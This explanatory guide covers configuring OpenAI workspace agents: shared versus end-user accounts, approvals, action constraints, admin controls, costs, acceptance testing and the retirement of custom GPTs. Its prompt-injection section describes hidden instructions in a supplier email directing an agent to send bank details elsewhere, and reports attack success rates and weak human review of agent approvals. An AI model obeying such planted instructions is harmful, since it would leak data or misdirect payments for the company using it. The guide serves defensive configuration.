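The builder has to decide whose accounts an agent uses, what it may do through them and when it must ask first. Administrators can narrow those choices for the whole workspace. These limits matter because instructions alone can't make an agent safe. An agent told never to discuss salaries may still do so if it misreads a question, but it can't reveal a payroll file its account doesn't have permission to open.

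### End-user and agent-owned accounts

The builder chooses either an end-user account or an agent-owned account for each connected app, so one agent can use both types. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, and the agent can reach only what that person can. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one connection for everyone, and nobody has to sign in during a run.

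An agent-owned account is more convenient, and sometimes it is the only option. Slack requires shared connections, and OpenAI says agents generally rely on them in other places where nobody is present to sign in. But a shared account can give colleagues more access than their own accounts would, because the outside service checks the permissions of the connected account, not those of the person using the agent.

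Suppose a company's finance lead builds an agent that answers budget questions from files on Google Drive. The lead connects their own account as the agent-owned account because it can already open everything the agent might need. The account can open every department's budget, the payroll spreadsheet and the papers for a planned acquisition, and it can edit the company's forecast. A marketing coordinator can run the agent, though the coordinator's own Google account can open only the marketing budget.

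The coordinator asks why marketing's staff costs rose in the spring. The agent searches Google Drive, finds the payroll spreadsheet and replies that one colleague's salary went up by $6,000. The question is reasonable and the answer is correct, but the salary leaks because Google Drive checks the finance lead's permissions rather than the coordinator's.

The coordinator then asks the agent to add $10,000 to marketing's autumn budget. The agent can make that change in the forecast because the finance lead can. Requiring approval may not help, because OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes approvals as requests to the agent's end users. The coordinator would therefore be approving their own request. Google Drive would record the change under the finance lead's name.

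Now suppose the IT department creates a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. OpenAI recommends using one for agent-owned connections where possible, and advises against a personal account unless the builder understands the risks. The account can read one folder, which holds the departmental budgets that all the agent's users may see, and edit one spreadsheet of requested budget changes.

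The coordinator makes the same two requests. The agent can't find the payroll spreadsheet, so it gives the total for staff costs from the marketing budget and suggests asking the finance team for the reasons. It adds the $10,000 to the spreadsheet of requests, and the finance lead decides later whether to change the forecast. Google Drive records the edit under the agent's own account. The agent also keeps working if the finance lead leaves the company.

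The service account is still a shared account, so everyone who can run the agent can read every budget in the folder. If the coordinator shouldn't see the HR department's budget, the builder can use end-user accounts or make a separate agent with its own service account for each department.

However, end-user accounts are not always safer. When the finance lead runs an agent through their own account, the agent can reach the payroll and acquisition files even if the question is about printer costs. A mistake by the agent could affect anything the lead can access. End-user accounts stop colleagues from using each other's permissions, while a limited service account reduces the damage the agent can do. An agent for senior staff may therefore need a limited account even if they could all sign in as themselves.

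### Approvals for write actions

The builder can also decide when the agent needs approval to change something in a connected app. OpenAI describes three settings:

- **Always ask**, the default, makes the agent request approval before every write action.
- **Never ask** lets it make changes in that app without approval.
- **Custom** lets the builder choose for particular write actions. An agent could add calendar events freely, for example, but ask before deleting one.

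Only some apps offer the second and third settings. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread titled "Custom per-action approvals missing from Workspace Agents" had five replies by 16 November 2026. With so few replies, it is hard to tell whether the product has a fault or the app never offered the setting. A builder who can't find the custom option should keep "Always ask" for the whole app and switch off any write actions the agent doesn't need. "Never ask" is a poor substitute because it removes the check on deletions as well as on harmless additions.

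These approval settings cover only changes. If an agent's account can open a payroll file, the agent can read it without asking anyone, so approvals would not have prevented the salary leak.

### Action constraints

Approvals leave each decision to a person, while an action constraint limits in advance what the agent may ask an app to do. OpenAI has also called these limits Connector Action Constraints. A constraint might allow an agent to send email only to addresses at the company's domain, or to read only a single Google Doc.

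The builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, and ChatGPT generates a rule for the builder to review. The rule is worth testing as well as reading. A rule for "staff only" might leave out a subsidiary that uses a different domain. The builder can also ask the agent to email their personal address, which the rule should block.

A constraint limits what the agent can request but does not filter what the service returns. Suppose an agent writes a weekly summary of emails from suppliers, and the company is secretly negotiating to buy one of them. The emails about the deal have "confidential" in the subject line, so the builder adds a constraint that stops the agent from searching the mailbox for that word. OpenAI uses this constraint as an example.

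The agent then searches for "March invoice", which the constraint allows. One result is an email that mentions a late invoice from March and also discusses the purchase price. The email service returns the whole message, including the subject line, because it matched a permitted search. The agent can now include the price in its summary.

The builder could add another constraint that lets the agent email only people within the company. The agent could then not email the summary to an outsider, but it could still send it to 40 employees on the mailing list. It might also post the price through another connected app, which would need its own constraint. A better solution is to give the agent a separate mailbox for routine supplier correspondence and keep emails about the negotiation out of it.

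Enterprise administrators may also be able to use the content controls OpenAI announced on 16 October 2026 for Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook email, which include a way to exclude emails with certain sensitivity labels. This comes closer to filtering what an app returns. But OpenAI did not mention workspace agents in the announcement, so an administrator should test the exclusion with a harmless labelled email before relying on it.

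### What administrators can restrict

OpenAI gives administrators four role permissions for agents:

- using agents, which lets members browse and run them;
- building agents, which covers creating, editing and duplicating them;
- publishing agents in the workspace directory;
- publishing agents that have agent-owned connections, including connections to the builder's personal account.

The last of these needs the most care, because it allows the arrangement that exposed the finance lead's files. The two publishing permissions may not cover every way of sharing an agent, because OpenAI describes publishing in terms of the directory. An administrator should check whether a builder without these permissions can still share an agent by link.

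Agents are off by default in Enterprise workspaces. New apps are generally off in Enterprise and Edu, though new workspaces start with some apps on. An Enterprise administrator can start cautiously by enabling very little. Business workspaces have apps on by default, so a cautious administrator there has to find what is already on and switch some of it off.

Since August, OpenAI has let Enterprise and Edu workspaces set eligible permissions to On, Off or Default in each custom role. A user with several roles has such a permission if any of them allows it. A contractor with publishing set to Off in one role can still publish if another role sets it to On, or sets it to Default and the workspace allows publishing. The safest arrangement is to turn a risky permission off for the workspace and on for one role that few people have.

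Administrators also decide which apps are available and, for many apps, which actions. For example, they could let all the workspace's agents read email but not send it. According to OpenAI, they can also set constraints for the whole workspace, such as a list of permitted email domains, so they don't have to rely on each builder to add them. When an app gains new actions, administrators can enable all of them, only those that read data, or none.

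Administrators can set a workspace-wide approval policy for apps, such as requiring ChatGPT to ask before it reads or changes anything. This policy applies to ordinary ChatGPT conversations but not to workspace agents, which follow the approval settings their builders choose. A company with a strict policy for conversations could still have an agent that sends email without asking.

### Checking and stopping agents

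To find such an agent, an administrator needs to see how colleagues have set up their agents. The Compliance API, which lets a company's own software retrieve records from ChatGPT, provides each agent's full configuration, its change history and a trace of every run. OpenAI also offers logs that a company can export to its security systems. They cover failed runs, requests to connected apps, skill use and changes to an agent's memory.

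These records help people investigate a problem but don't prevent it. OpenAI aims for 99% of events to appear in the logs within 30 minutes, but a recipient may have read a mistaken email by then. Coverage also varies between apps, and OpenAI advises companies to check what each one records before relying on the logs for compliance.

The Compliance API is available only to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Business administrators can see how often people use an agent, but they can't tell from that whether it opened the wrong file. A small company on the Business plan could keep a list of its agents, with the owner, accounts and approval settings of each, and ask the owners to confirm the details every month. This is a weaker check because it depends on the owners answering accurately.

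OpenAI said when it launched workspace agents that administrators could suspend them. Its security overview, published a week later, described how to unpublish or delete an agent through the admin console or the Compliance Platform. Deleting an agent would be drastic if someone might fix the fault in an hour. The overview does not explain whether unpublishing an agent also stops its scheduled runs.

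A company should therefore have a second way to stop an agent. If the agent uses a service account, the IT department can disable that account in Google Drive or the email system, which cuts off the agent's access regardless of its status in ChatGPT. Disabling the finance lead's personal account would also lock out the finance lead.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. A supplier's message might include a sentence instructing any AI that reads it to send the company's bank details to a new address. The model receives both its builder's instructions and the supplier's message as text, and it cannot always distinguish which to follow. The person running the agent may never see the hidden sentence.

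Custom GPTs can face the same attack when they read web pages or use apps. The attack can do more damage through an agent that has a shared account, reads whatever arrives overnight and can make changes without approval.

At launch, OpenAI said that built-in safeguards help agents follow their instructions when they encounter misleading content, including prompt injection. Its later guidance for administrators mentions testing, monitoring, access controls and several layers of protection, but OpenAI also states that these measures "do not eliminate" the risk.

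*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents by planting instructions in outside material. The agents ran on 13 leading models and worked in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

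The competition did not test workspace agents, and companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's tests of later models found broadly similar attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that between 2.94% and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against the three versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives an October score for GPT-6 Sol, which implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. The competition and OpenAI used different attacks, so their results don't show which models resist attacks best.

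These percentages don't measure a particular company's chance of suffering a breach. Most emails contain no attack, and participants in a competition try much harder than an ordinary correspondent. But a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company should therefore assume that an agent reading outside material will occasionally follow a hidden instruction, and use the agent's accounts and constraints to limit what it can do when that happens.

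### Approvals and unattended work

Requiring approval for every change gives a person a chance to stop a mistake or an attack, but it also removes much of the reason for using an agent. If an agent files 40 support tickets a day and comments on each, "Always ask" produces 80 approval requests. At 15 seconds each, someone spends 20 minutes a day on them, and any ticket that arrives overnight waits until morning.

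The larger problem is that people stop reading approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frequent requests in Codex frustrated users and led some to switch to a mode without these checks.

Anthropic has published figures on how well people review these requests in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article from the software company Unless, reports that users approved 97% of requests, perhaps because most were harmless. But human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. People may do better with workspace agents, because most office workers can judge a draft email more easily than a programmer can judge an unfamiliar command. Even so, a company shouldn't count on someone spotting the one bad request among 80.

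*Unless* argues for limits that people set in advance and software enforces, together with a record of what happened. This works well for routine changes that are easy to undo. For example, the support agent could add comments to tickets without approval if its account can reach only one project and cannot delete anything. A bad comment would be a nuisance, but a colleague could remove it.

Approval is still worth the interruption when an action is hard to reverse or sends information outside the company. People are also more likely to read a request carefully if they get three a day instead of 80. Payments, deletions and emails to customers should require approval even if the agent has made no mistakes so far, because a month of good results is little evidence of how it would respond to an attack it hasn't yet faced.

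An agent that works overnight doesn't need "Never ask" for every action. The finance agent could read invoices at 2 a.m., add them to a spreadsheet without approval and leave its emails as drafts for someone to check in the morning. An agent is riskiest when it reads messages from outsiders, has access to private data and can send information out without approval. If a task seems to need all three, the builder should split it between two agents or leave the sending to a person.

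### A starting configuration

The settings below suit a team's first agent, such as one that answers questions from company files and records requests in a spreadsheet. They are cautious because relaxing a setting after checking the agent's runs for a few weeks is easier than recovering data it has disclosed.

| Setting | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for runs in ChatGPT | End-user accounts, unless the users have much wider access than the task needs | Each person sees only what their own permissions allow. |
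| Accounts for Slack or unattended runs | A service account limited to the necessary files | Nobody can sign in during the run, and a personal account would expose everything its owner can open. |
| Audience | Named colleagues who may all see everything the shared account can reach | The service account doesn't distinguish between the people using it. |
| App actions | Reading, plus only the write actions the task requires | The agent can't misuse an action that is switched off. |
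| New app actions | Off until an administrator has reviewed them | An update to an app could otherwise give agents abilities that nobody has considered. |
| Write approvals | "Always ask" for every app | The team can see which changes the agent proposes before deciding which are safe to automate. |
| Action constraints | Email only to the company's domain, and edits only to named files where the app supports this | The limits still apply when a person approves too quickly or the model follows a hidden instruction. |
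| Role permissions | Running agents for the whole team, building for a few trained people, and publishing with agent-owned connections for one or two reviewers | Many people can benefit from an agent, but a mistake with a shared account affects everyone who uses it. |
| Monitoring | A weekly check of agents' configurations through the Compliance API, or a monthly review by their owners on the Business plan | Builders can change approval settings after the first review. |
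| Emergency stop | A named person who can disable the service account | This cuts off the agent's access to the company's data even if nobody can find the right control in ChatGPT. |

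## Running an agent and judging its results

Whether a workspace agent starts on request, on a schedule or from another program affects who notices if a run fails. It can also change the monthly bill more than tenfold.

### Requests and schedules

In ChatGPT, a person can open the agent from the Agents page and type a request, or type @ and the agent's name in an ordinary conversation. This is the best way to run a new agent because the person who made the request is there to read the answer, sign in to an app or approve a change.

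To schedule an agent, the builder chooses how often it runs and whether it works in ChatGPT or in a connected Slack channel. The builder can also add instructions to clarify requests that would otherwise be ambiguous. For example, "orders from last Monday to last Sunday" is clearer than "this week's orders", which could mean five days or seven and would cover very little time if the agent ran at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

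Failures are harder to notice when an agent runs on a schedule, because nobody is waiting for a reply. If the Friday sales report doesn't appear, the team may assume someone cancelled it. A run that is waiting for a person's approval looks much the same to them. A simple precaution is to have the agent post something every time, even if only "No new complaints this week", and to make one person responsible for following up if nothing arrives.

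### Slack

Setting up Slack takes more work than setting up a schedule, and some of it needs a Slack administrator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* lists the requirements, which include a paid Slack plan and permission for members to create user groups. The permission matters because each agent's Slack handle (the name people type to call it) is a user group, so a builder who can't create groups can't give the agent a handle. Companies that use Slack's Enterprise Grid have to approve the app for the whole organisation first and then add it to each Slack workspace.

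Because an agent in Slack must use shared connections, who is in the channel matters as much as the agent's settings. Adding a contractor to the channel could let them query the company's sales database through the agent.

The builder then decides when the agent should reply. With "Only reply when @mentioned", it replies when someone mentions it and can also answer relevant follow-up messages in the same thread. The other setting lets it reply without a mention, but OpenAI's pages describe this setting differently. The main help page refers to "every message in the channel", while the Slack page calls the option "Respond to all relevant messages". A builder can check whether the agent answers off-topic messages by posting a few in a test channel.

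An agent that replies without being mentioned suits a help channel, where nearly every new message is a question. In a general discussion channel, it would be a nuisance and possibly expensive. If a channel gets 50 messages on each of 21 working days, an agent that answered them all would run 1,050 times a month. If it ran only when mentioned, and people mentioned it four times a day, it would run 84 times, plus any follow-ups.

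The builder can add instructions for each channel, such as to keep answers short or leave questions about pay to the HR team. If the company connects the agent to a different Slack workspace, ChatGPT removes the agent's previous channels, and someone has to set them up again.

### Triggers from other programs

The builder can let another program, such as a form for new suppliers, start the agent by adding an API channel, which gives the agent a trigger ID. The program sends an access token along with a message containing the supplier's details. The token works like a password and shows that the request comes from someone allowed to run the agent.

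If OpenAI accepts the request, it replies with the code "202 Accepted", a standard web response meaning that the server has taken the request but hasn't finished the work. OpenAI's guide *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (June 2026) said the reply contained only this code, without the agent's answer or a number for tracking the run. A program could therefore record a success even if the agent failed a minute later.

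According to OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*, the reply now includes a link to the ChatGPT conversation, though the main help page warns that the link can be empty. Developers can also get a run ID by adding a line to the request that turns on a beta feature. Their program can then use the ID to check the run's status, but it still can't retrieve the agent's answer.

| What the program receives | What it means | What to check |
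|---|---|---|
| 401, 403 or 404 | The token is invalid, its owner can't run the agent, or the trigger ID is wrong. | The token, the agent's sharing settings and the ID |
| 409 | The agent or its API channel can't run. | Whether someone has published the agent and the channel is active |
| 202 | The run is in the queue. | Whether the result arrives |
| Status "suspended" | The agent is waiting for an outside action or tool. | Whether it needs something from a person or a connected service |
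| Status "failed" | The run could not start or did not finish. | The error code, then the agent's apps and instructions |
| Status "completed" | The run ended without a reported failure. | Whether the result is in the right place and correct |

Even a "completed" status doesn't show that the work is right, because an agent could finish normally after putting the supplier in the wrong category. The June guide advises developers to give each event its own request number and have the agent include it in whatever it writes. If the supplier form produced 40 requests yesterday and only 38 of their numbers appear in the spreadsheet, someone can look up the missing two. This check also works without the beta feature.

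If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the program can't determine whether OpenAI received the request. Sending it again could start a second run and create a duplicate ticket. To prevent this, the program can attach an idempotency key to each event. If a second request has the same key, OpenAI returns the original outcome instead of starting another run.

Some triggers fail for reasons the builder can't fix. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Workspace Agents API trigger consistently returns HTTP 409 in a ChatGPT Business workspace*, a user described an agent that worked normally in ChatGPT but returned an error every time it was triggered through the API. Replacing the token, recreating the API channel and building a new agent didn't clear the error. OpenAI's support team thought the likely cause was the workspace's access to the feature or a fault in setting up the trigger.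 This is one user's experience, but it is a good reason to test the trigger before a developer builds a form around it.

The API doesn't return the agent's answer in its reply, so triggers don't suit programs that need the answer immediately, such as a web page that gives customers instant quotations. OpenAI recommends another approach in such cases, and also when the agent would have no lasting place to put its result.

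### What the agent remembers

An agent's memory carries over between conversations, so a correction an analyst makes on Monday can still apply when the same analyst asks again on Tuesday. But the agent keeps its memory of each ChatGPT user separate from its memory of each Slack channel, according to OpenAI's April security overview.

Corrections given to an agent in ChatGPT don't carry over to Slack, and corrections given in one Slack channel don't carry over to another. This can confuse a team that tests an agent in ChatGPT and then moves it to Slack. Suppose an analyst tells the sales agent in ChatGPT to leave refunds out of the weekly total. The agent saves the instruction, and the next three test reports are correct. The analyst then schedules the report in the sales channel, where the agent has no record of the instruction and includes refunds again. If the agent also reports to the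 finance channel, the analyst has to correct it there too.

When memory is shared in Slack, one person's mistaken correction may affect everybody in the channel. Memory is therefore better for details that only matter to one person or channel, such as a preferred chart format, than for rules that always apply.

The overview doesn't specify which memory a triggered run uses, but a program can give several events the same conversation key so that they continue one conversation. For example, three updates about the same supplier could share a key, so that the agent sees the first two when the third arrives. It is safest to include anything else the agent needs to know in the message that starts the run.

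### What a run costs

Since the free period ended on 6 July 2026, two months later than first planned, OpenAI has charged credits according to the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In late November OpenAI listed a single model for workspace agents, GPT-5.6, at these rates:

- 100 credits per million input tokens, which cover the instructions, files and messages the model reads;
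- 10 credits per million cached input tokens, which are input the system has recently processed and can reuse;
- 500 credits per million output tokens, which the model writes.

An older price list, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Business, Enterprise/Edu)*, includes a worked example for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The table applies the current rates to the same run.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Credits with GPT-5.5 | Credits with GPT-5.6 |
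|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 20,000 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Cached input | 80,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Output | 5,000 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Total | 105,000 | 7.25 | 5.30 |

Output makes up less than 5% of the tokens in this example but nearly half the cost. Asking for a one-page summary instead of a five-page report could therefore save more than removing a few paragraphs from the instructions.

OpenAI estimates that a typical run uses 5 to 25 credits. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI gave the same range for GPT-5.5 and the rates have since fallen by 20% for input and by a third for output. A company can get a better estimate by running the agent ten times on ordinary work and checking how many credits it used.

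Some Enterprise customers pay in dollars instead of credits. OpenAI charges them $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output, so the example run costs about 21 cents. Based on the two price lists, a credit is worth about 4 cents and a typical run costs between 20 cents and $1, though the actual price of a credit depends on the customer's plan and contract. Prices may also rise, because OpenAI described the same GPT-5.6 rates for its Codex and ChatGPT Work products as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November.

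At 4 cents a credit and 5 credits a run, the Slack agent that answers all 1,050 messages would cost about $210 a month, while the one that answers only when mentioned would cost about $17.

The plans handle these charges differently. On Business, each seat includes some usage, which agents share with Codex, ChatGPT Work and the Microsoft Office add-ins, so an employee who writes a lot of code with Codex may have little left for agents. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* explains that the workspace can buy credits for use beyond that allowance. Without credits, ChatGPT blocks the feature when the allowance runs out.

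Enterprise workspaces that use credits draw on a shared pool. The default overage limit is "No limit", so eligible use can continue at extra cost after the pool runs out unless an owner sets a limit. It is less clear whether the new charges for agent runs apply to Edu. OpenAI's 6 July notice applied the new charges for spreadsheet tasks to both Enterprise and Edu but mentioned only Enterprise for agent runs, so universities may need to check their contracts.

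Business owners also need to check the automatic reload setting, which buys more credits when the balance gets low. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* warns that leaving the monthly recharge limit blank allows unlimited purchases. Administrators can set monthly limits for each type of seat and each user, but none are set by default. As of April, OpenAI offered no budget cap for an individual agent, so a badly configured one could use credits that the rest of the team needed.

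### When the time saved disappears

For most office tasks, the staff time spent checking and correcting an agent's work costs more than the credits. Suppose an agent runs 20 times a month, and each run saves an employee 30 minutes but takes someone 10 minutes to check. The agent saves 600 minutes and the checks take 200, so the net saving is 6 hours and 40 minutes a month.

Three costs still have to come out of that:

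- **Credits.** At 15 credits a run, the agent uses 300 credits a month, or about $12. If an hour of the employee's time costs the company $40, that is equivalent to 18 minutes.
- **Setup.** Eight hours of building and testing, spread over a year, comes to 40 minutes a month.
- **Corrected errors.** These depend on how often the agent is wrong and how long each mistake takes to put right.

After credits and setup, 342 minutes remain for correcting errors. That total divided by the time each correction takes is the number of bad runs that would erase the gain.

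| Time to correct one bad run | Bad runs a month that cancel the gain | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (doing the task again by hand) | 11.4 | 57% |
| 1 hour | 5.7 | 29% |
| 2 hours | 2.9 | 14% |
| 4 hours (for example, after a wrong figure has reached customers) | 1.4 | 7% |

An agent that drafts internal summaries can be wrong often and still save time, because an employee can discard a bad draft and write a new one. An agent that sends prices to customers has to be much more reliable.

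The result depends heavily on checking time. If checking takes 25 minutes instead of 10, the monthly gain falls from 400 minutes to 100, and only 42 remain after credits and setup. If each error takes an hour to correct, an error rate of 3.5% would cancel the remaining gain. It is therefore worth having the agent show its sources and totals, even if that uses a few more output tokens.

Skipping the checks would save another 200 minutes a month, before counting the time spent correcting mistakes. Suppose a mistake takes one hour to correct if someone catches it in a check, and four hours if it gets out. At an error rate of 10%, the agent saves 222 minutes a month with checks and only 62 without them. Skipping the checks saves more time only if the error rate is below about 5.6%. Even then, the calculation covers only lost time, and some mistakes, such as sending one customer's data to another,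 do harm that can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

New agents usually take more time than they save at first. In this example, the eight hours of setup exceed the time saved in the first month. With one bad run a month that takes an hour to correct, the agent makes up for its setup time about halfway through the second month. An agent for a weekly report takes much longer to do so because it runs only four or five times a month.

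### Evidence on time saved and reliability

The best-known figure for time saved comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, where Ankur Bhatt of Rippling, a customer, said that Rippling's sales agent took over work that used to take five or six hours a week. If he meant hours per sales representative, that is 22 to 26 hours a month for each one, several times the saving in the example above.

However, Bhatt's five or six hours a week are the time the old work took, so they correspond to the 30 minutes in the calculation, not the 20 left after checking. If Rippling's representatives spent a third of the old time checking the agent's briefings, they would save between 3 hours 20 minutes and 4 hours a week, before subtracting time for corrections. Bhatt didn't say how long they spent on checks or how anyone measured the original hours. The statement is reasonable evidence that the agent replaced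 a real chore, but the figure isn't a sound basis for another company's budget.

OpenAI said that its accounting agent finishes its work "in minutes", which similarly leaves out the time its reviewers need.

There is even less evidence on reliability. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's main help page for agents gives a success rate for office work. The prompt-injection competition tested whether agents could resist attackers, so its results don't show how often an agent gets a routine report right. Even a good general test of office tasks would miss many causes of failure at a particular company, such as an outdated price list or an unwritten rule. A company therefore has to collect most of this evidence itself.

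The analytics in ChatGPT show how many times an agent has run and how many people have used it. These counts are useful for finding abandoned agents, but they don't measure quality. An agent scheduled to write a weekly report adds to its run count even if nobody reads the report. A poor agent may have more runs than a good one because people have to repeat their questions. The number of users can also mislead, since employees may have no choice about using an agent, such as the one that handles software requests.

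A more useful record would show how many results people accepted without changes, how long they spent on corrections, and which mistakes they found only later. A spreadsheet with one row per run is enough for a small team.

### A short acceptance test

Before relying on an agent, a team can test it on work whose correct result it already knows.

1. Collect 20 past cases, including about five awkward ones. Write down the correct result for each and, if possible, how long the work took a person.
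2. Decide what counts as a failure before seeing any answers. A wrong figure should count, and so should a missing source or an action taken when the agent should have stopped to ask.
3. Start the runs in the way the agent will start in normal use, but send the results to a test channel or folder. An agent that passes in the preview can still fail in Slack if a shared connection is missing. For a trigger, send one event twice with the same retry key and check that only one result appears.
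4. Ask someone who didn't build the agent to compare the results with the known ones, open the sources and time each check.
5. Repeat three of the cases on another day. If the agent makes a different decision on the same facts, count that as a failure.
6. Put the measured times and error rate into the break-even calculation. Reject the agent if the gain disappears, or if it makes even one mistake that the company could not accept in real work.

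Passing all 20 cases is encouraging, but the agent could still make frequent mistakes. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent cases in a row, and in the table above, a 14% error rate cancels the gain when each mistake takes two hours to correct. Skipping the checks becomes worthwhile only when the error rate is below 5.6%. To be similarly confident of that, the team would need about 53 runs without a failure. At 20 runs a month, someone should therefore check every result for most of the first three months.

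The team should keep the 20 cases and run them again whenever someone changes the instructions or OpenAI changes the model. In mid-2026, OpenAI's price list for agents included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but by late November it included only GPT-5.6. An agent that passed in June may therefore be running on a model the team has never tested.

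## How the planned conversion became a retirement

OpenAI promised in April 2026 that it would soon make it easy to convert custom GPTs into workspace agents. On 11 September it announced that it would retire GPTs and help their creators move to plugins. The release note announcing the retirement did not mention workspace agents or the earlier promise.

### The timeline

OpenAI restricted personal accounts first. By mid-August, its help page on editing GPTs stated that people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could no longer create or publish new ones. The exact start date is unclear, but a user of OpenAI's forum quoted the restriction on 18 August in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response on the next user* (2026), a report about an unrelated fault. People could still use their existing GPTs, and edit them if their subscription allowed it. Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces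 could still create new ones.

OpenAI closed GPTs to new personal builders about a month before it announced that it would retire GPTs. In April it had promised only that GPTs would "remain available" while teams tried agents, so the closure did not break that promise.

The September notice covered every plan, but OpenAI published detailed dates only for Enterprise workspaces and told users on other plans to follow the notices in their accounts. It later changed several of the dates.

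| Date | Event | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces workspace agents and promises a way to convert GPTs | |
| By mid-August | Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs | |
| 11 September | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPTs | |
| 22 September | Planned start of migration to plugins in Enterprise workspaces | 17 September |
| 26 October | Affected Enterprise workspaces can no longer create GPTs | 25 September |
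| 11 December | Standard retirement date | |
| 28 February 2027 | Retirement in Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral | 11 February 2027 |

The two earlier September dates come from coverage of the first schedule on the blog of Pickaxe, a company that sells its own tool for building AI assistants. By late October, OpenAI's release note listed the later dates but was still dated 11 September. OpenAI most likely revised the note without changing its date, so administrators who saved the original schedule may want to check it against the current one.

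Moving the creation cutoff gave Enterprise builders another month to make GPTs but did not make those GPTs last any longer. A GPT created on 26 October would have 46 days before the standard retirement date.

Workspaces that follow FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, could still create GPTs after 26 October. In late October, OpenAI set their retirement date at 11 February 2027, the same as for workspaces with an approved deferral. The deferral date has since moved to 28 February for Enterprise workspaces, according to *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German-language guide to the retirement based on OpenAI's FAQ as of 7 December. The FedRAMP date may have moved too, but an administrator should confirm this with OpenAI before relying on the extra 17 days.

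The retirement date of a public GPT depends on where it was built. According to OpenAI, a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace follows the Enterprise timetable even for people who use it from a personal account. A student on the Free plan could therefore lose one GPT on 11 December but keep another until February if it was built by a company with a deferral.

### What happened to the promised conversion

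OpenAI almost certainly never released a tool that converts a GPT directly into a workspace agent. Its Enterprise and Edu release notes list no such tool between 22 April and 26 October, though they list much smaller changes, such as removing the word "Beta" from the app directory in May.

The missing entry is not proof, because the notes are incomplete. For example, they omit the ability to invite named colleagues to an agent, which builders had by the autumn. OpenAI could also have tested a converter privately with a few customers. But a tool for general use would need instructions, and the migration OpenAI documents is to plugins. Januschewsky describes a "Migrate to plugin" command in the list of a user's own GPTs. By early October, people who tried to create a new GPT also saw a suggestion to create a plugin, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to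 Plugin Architecture* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have changed its plans during the summer. On 3 June it was still recommending workspace agents as one of two replacements for Agent Builder, its tool for developers. On 9 July it brought plugins into ChatGPT, and by 11 September it was recommending them to owners of GPTs.

Users may still be able to reuse a GPT's instructions in a workspace agent, because the migration turns them into a skill inside the new plugin, and workspace agents can use skills. However, someone would still have to build the agent, choose its accounts and set its schedule, so this falls well short of the easy conversion OpenAI promised.

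### What a plugin is

A plugin is a package that gives ChatGPT instructions and tools for a particular kind of work. According to THE Journal, it can contain one or more skills, an MCP server, or both. Skills hold instructions and reference material, and the server connects ChatGPT to outside systems. A plugin can also include ready-made apps.

Plugins are older than workspace agents. OpenAI introduced them in Codex on 26 March 2026, almost four weeks before it promised to convert GPTs into agents. In July it replaced ChatGPT's app directory with a plugin directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. These plugins have little in common with the original plugins that OpenAI launched in 2023 and later withdrew.

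A typical plugin, for the customer-support service Zendesk, helps staff review tickets, look up a customer's history and prepare replies. Each employee connects their own Zendesk account, so installing the plugin doesn't give anyone access to tickets they couldn't already see. Another plugin, Data, analyses business figures. A user types @Data in a conversation and asks a question, such as why sales fell in March.

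Since 29 September, some plugins have also been able to add interactive panels, forms, and viewers or editors for certain file types, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

The main difference is that a workspace agent runs by itself, while a plugin supplies instructions and tools to something else that runs, such as a ChatGPT conversation, a Codex task or an agent. The travel-expenses GPT makes a good plugin because it only needs to work when an employee asks for help. Its questions and spending rules would go into a skill, with the rate tables as reference files. Employees could then use the plugin in an ordinary conversation instead of opening a separate version of ChatGPT.

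The Friday sales report, by contrast, needs more than a plugin. A plugin could contain the report's format, the method for comparing two weeks and a connection to Google Drive, but an agent or a scheduled task would have to use it at 3 p.m. on Friday. Some plugins can now notify ChatGPT of an event in a connected app, such as a new message, and ChatGPT can then start an automation, but the automation still does the work.

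GPT owners should therefore not expect migration to turn their GPTs into agents. The new plugin may work with more parts of ChatGPT than the GPT did, but it has no schedule or account of its own.

### ChatGPT Work, dots and Space

While OpenAI was changing its plans for GPTs, it also launched several products that do some of the same work as workspace agents.

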